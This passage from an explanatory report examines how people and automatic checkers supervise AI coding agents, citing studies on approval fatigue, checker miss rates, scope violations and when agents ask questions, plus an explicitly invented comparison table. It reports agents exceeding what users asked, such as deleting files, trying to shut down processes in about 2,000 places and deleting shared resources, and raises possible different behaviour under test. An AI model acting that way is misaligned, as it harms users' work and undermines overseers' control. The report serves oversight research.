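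As with the hospital's clerks, an overall approval rate does not measure how many bad requests people catch. To measure that, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and once in each session replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker, a second model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

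The testers were real people, but they worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage their own code, so they may have been less careful than developers are at work. Anthropic also sells the checker that did better. These limitations do not explain the decline over a session as easily, and that decline resembles what one would expect from vigilance research.

Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

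Some people stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do.

### Better requests and automatic checkers

An agent's request for permission can look harmless when the reason to refuse it arose several steps earlier. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so a reviewer who sees only the permission request has no reason to object.

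*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of presenting such requests to 80 volunteers, with 20 assigned to each design. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
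| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 27 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 32 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 44 |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 43 |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. The improved requests took twice as long to review, which matters little for 12 decisions but a great deal for several hundred. These reviewers had nothing else to do, and half the requests they saw were unsafe, so people at work would probably miss more unsafe requests.

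Automatic checkers do not get tired, but they also make mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of its checker mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the checker for high-stakes systems.

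Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. However, users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task.

Independent tests were much less favourable. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on 128 maintenance tasks with no people involved. The agents' checkers approved 54% to 93% of actions that exceeded the task's permitted scope.

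The two sets of results are compatible, because Anthropic's testers faced obviously dangerous commands, while 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' tests were wrong only because of a rule that nobody had stated. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that some belong to a colleague. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers missed between 8% and 26% of those actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Stating the limits of a task therefore seems to help more than improving the checker.

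### The same agent with more or less supervision

Few experiments vary human involvement while keeping the agent the same. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) did so with 113 people from outside the software industry. The agent was a script that went through the same 18 actions for everyone, such as booking a ride and replying to messages. Seven of the actions exceeded what the user had asked for.

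| | Person approves every action | AI allows some, person decides the rest | Person sets rules beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, which postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the excess actions that the agent asked about.

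The comparison has two weaknesses. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting participants later, without random assignment. Some "excess" actions may also have been welcome, since almost everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the middle design cut requests by nearly half and blocked almost as much as having the person review every action, because the AI passed all seven excess actions to the person and handled harmless actions itself.

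In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared whole products in about 7,500 runs without people. A product that stops to ask before continuing went beyond its instructions in 0.2–4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Three more permissive products did so in 5.4–27.7% of runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. The products differ in more than their approval rules. The score also doesn't measure whether the agent finished the job, so the cautious product may have done less work.

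Supervision can help when an agent uses a computer through its screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising such an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks. However, they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and what it was doing on the screen.

### How permissions change with experience

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, researchers analysed millions of real interactions with the company's agents. A summary on jc-aiwiki gives the main figures for Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with at least 750. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.)

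These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it, which is a form of adaptable automation. But automatic approval may have risen partly because people found a setting that was off by default, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with agents from the start. More interruptions also do not mean people catch more of the agent's mistakes.

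Salerno and colleagues warn developers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. An adaptive system that raised its autonomy whenever a user approved 50 requests in a row could do so just when the user had stopped reading the requests.

### When agents stop to ask

Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, where an agent always stops, from escalation, where it stops when it judges that it should not continue alone. Escalation saves human time only if the agent's judgement is good.

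According to ai-agent-economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. This finding doesn't show whether Claude Code asked at the right moments.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents decide what to ask a human by removing three to five essential facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could get each fact by asking another language model that simulated a human. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the facts, but 39% when it had to decide what to ask. On programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. The other three models had similar or larger drops on the database tasks.

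Counting questions would reward an agent that asks about everything. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine precision, the share of questions that concern a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about:

*Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

An agent that uncovers four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80%, but if only 8% of its questions concern a gap, its score is 14.5%.

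Newer models still rarely ask clarifying questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which also used simulated users, GPT-6 Astra asked one in 23% of information tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and every other model in 5% or less. Only 24% of all the models' questions concerned something the user had left out, and 53% concerned something the user had already said. Instructions made a large difference on tasks that required an action. Agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review first and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead.

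A success rate can hide this weakness, because an agent that guesses may guess right. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviews 78 successful runs on ambiguous requests. In 69 of them, the agent chose an item when at least two still fitted the request.

Simulated humans answer immediately and never lose their place in other work, but real users may be supervising several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) shows mathematically that giving an agent more work it can do without an answer may lead it to ask sooner, which increases the demand on the person. A team will not see this effect if it tests only one agent per person.

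### A coding agent at three permission levels

Suppose a team wants to choose a permission level for a coding agent:

- **Suggest:** the agent proposes changes and commands, and the developer carries them out.
- **Ask first:** the agent edits project files freely, but asks before doing anything else.
- **Automatic:** the agent does everything, a checker blocks what looks dangerous, and the developer reviews the finished work.

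The team prepares 100 tasks, such as fixing a bug or clearing out old files, and runs them at each level with the same model on fresh copies of the same project. A different group of developers works at each level. For every task, the team lists beforehand what the agent may change, and counts any other change as harmful. Some tasks include a temptation, as in one used by Qu and colleagues, where a folder of rubbish also contains the only copy of some passwords.

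A harmful action counts as caught if the checker or developer stops it, or if the developer undoes it with nothing lost. These results are invented.

| Per 100 tasks | Suggest | Ask first | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Completed with no uncaught harm | 81 | 82 | 82 |
| Human minutes | 1,500 | 600 | 250 |
| Harmful actions attempted | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Harmful actions caught | 9 | 8 | 7 |
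| Harmful actions not caught | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The automatic level completes the most tasks, but its lead over "ask first" disappears when harmful runs no longer count as successes. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety test for agents that use computers, separates safe success from unsafe completion for this reason.

The best level depends on how much an uncaught harmful action costs. If each one takes *H* minutes to put right, the total cost in minutes is:

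- *Suggest: 1,500 + H*
- *Ask first: 600 + 4H*
- *Automatic: 250 + 7H*

The automatic level takes the least time if *H* is below about 117 minutes, "ask first" takes the least from there to 300 minutes, and "suggest" takes the least above that. Recovering from lost passwords might take days, so the team could use the automatic level for most work and bar the agent from that folder.

The difference between four and seven uncaught actions could easily be chance. The team would need about 900 tasks per level to tell 4% from 7% reliably, according to the formula used earlier for the hospital's clerks. The agent can easily run that many, but supervising them would take developers a lot of time. The team can instead run the agent alone thousands of times to measure how often it attempts harmful actions, and plant harmful requests in a smaller number of human sessions to measure how often people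 catch them. Multiplying the attempt rate by the share missed gives an estimate of uncaught harm. The planted requests have to resemble the agent's real mistakes and should come after dozens of ordinary ones.

### What carries over from operator research

Findings on attention seem to carry over well to AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. The participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but they often missed faults that passed the checks, and they remained confident in the code. A trial therefore needs both kinds of fault.

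Claude Code's automatic mode goes back to asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. This is adaptive automation with a clear trigger, but it returns decisions to someone who may not have followed the work for an hour. The lumberjack effect suggests that person would struggle, so the team should test this handoff separately.

A less familiar problem is that one mistake can affect thousands of things, because an agent can act on them all with a single command, whereas a clerk's approval covers one booking. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to shut down processes in about 2,000 places at once and delete computing resources that other work was using, but the checker stopped it. The table above would count this as one harmful action, so a team should also record how many things each action affects. It can also limit how many a single approval covers.

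Practitioners often review an agent's work late; 52% of those in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they check the result once the agent has finished. How long a mistake goes unnoticed and how much of the damage someone can still undo are then more useful measures than takeover time. Takeover time is central for drivers and pilots, but it means little when a developer first looks at the work the next morning.

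Models change more often than aircraft or control rooms. Qu and colleagues found that changing only the model inside a product shifted the rate of overstepping by up to 15.9 percentage points. A stronger model is not necessarily safer. When Yang and colleagues gave one product's checker a stronger model, the checker missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 before. Agent-only tests need few enough resources that developers can repeat them for every new model, while trials with people can follow the retesting rules described earlier.

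Agents may also behave differently in a test. In matched runs by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code never overstepped when the instructions spelled out what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs when they did not. The agent may simply have followed clearer instructions, without recognising a test. But a team that writes careful limits into its test tasks will underestimate the harm in ordinary use, where people write vague requests such as "clean up this folder". The team should take its test tasks from real requests, keep the original wording, and compare the results with logs from actual work.
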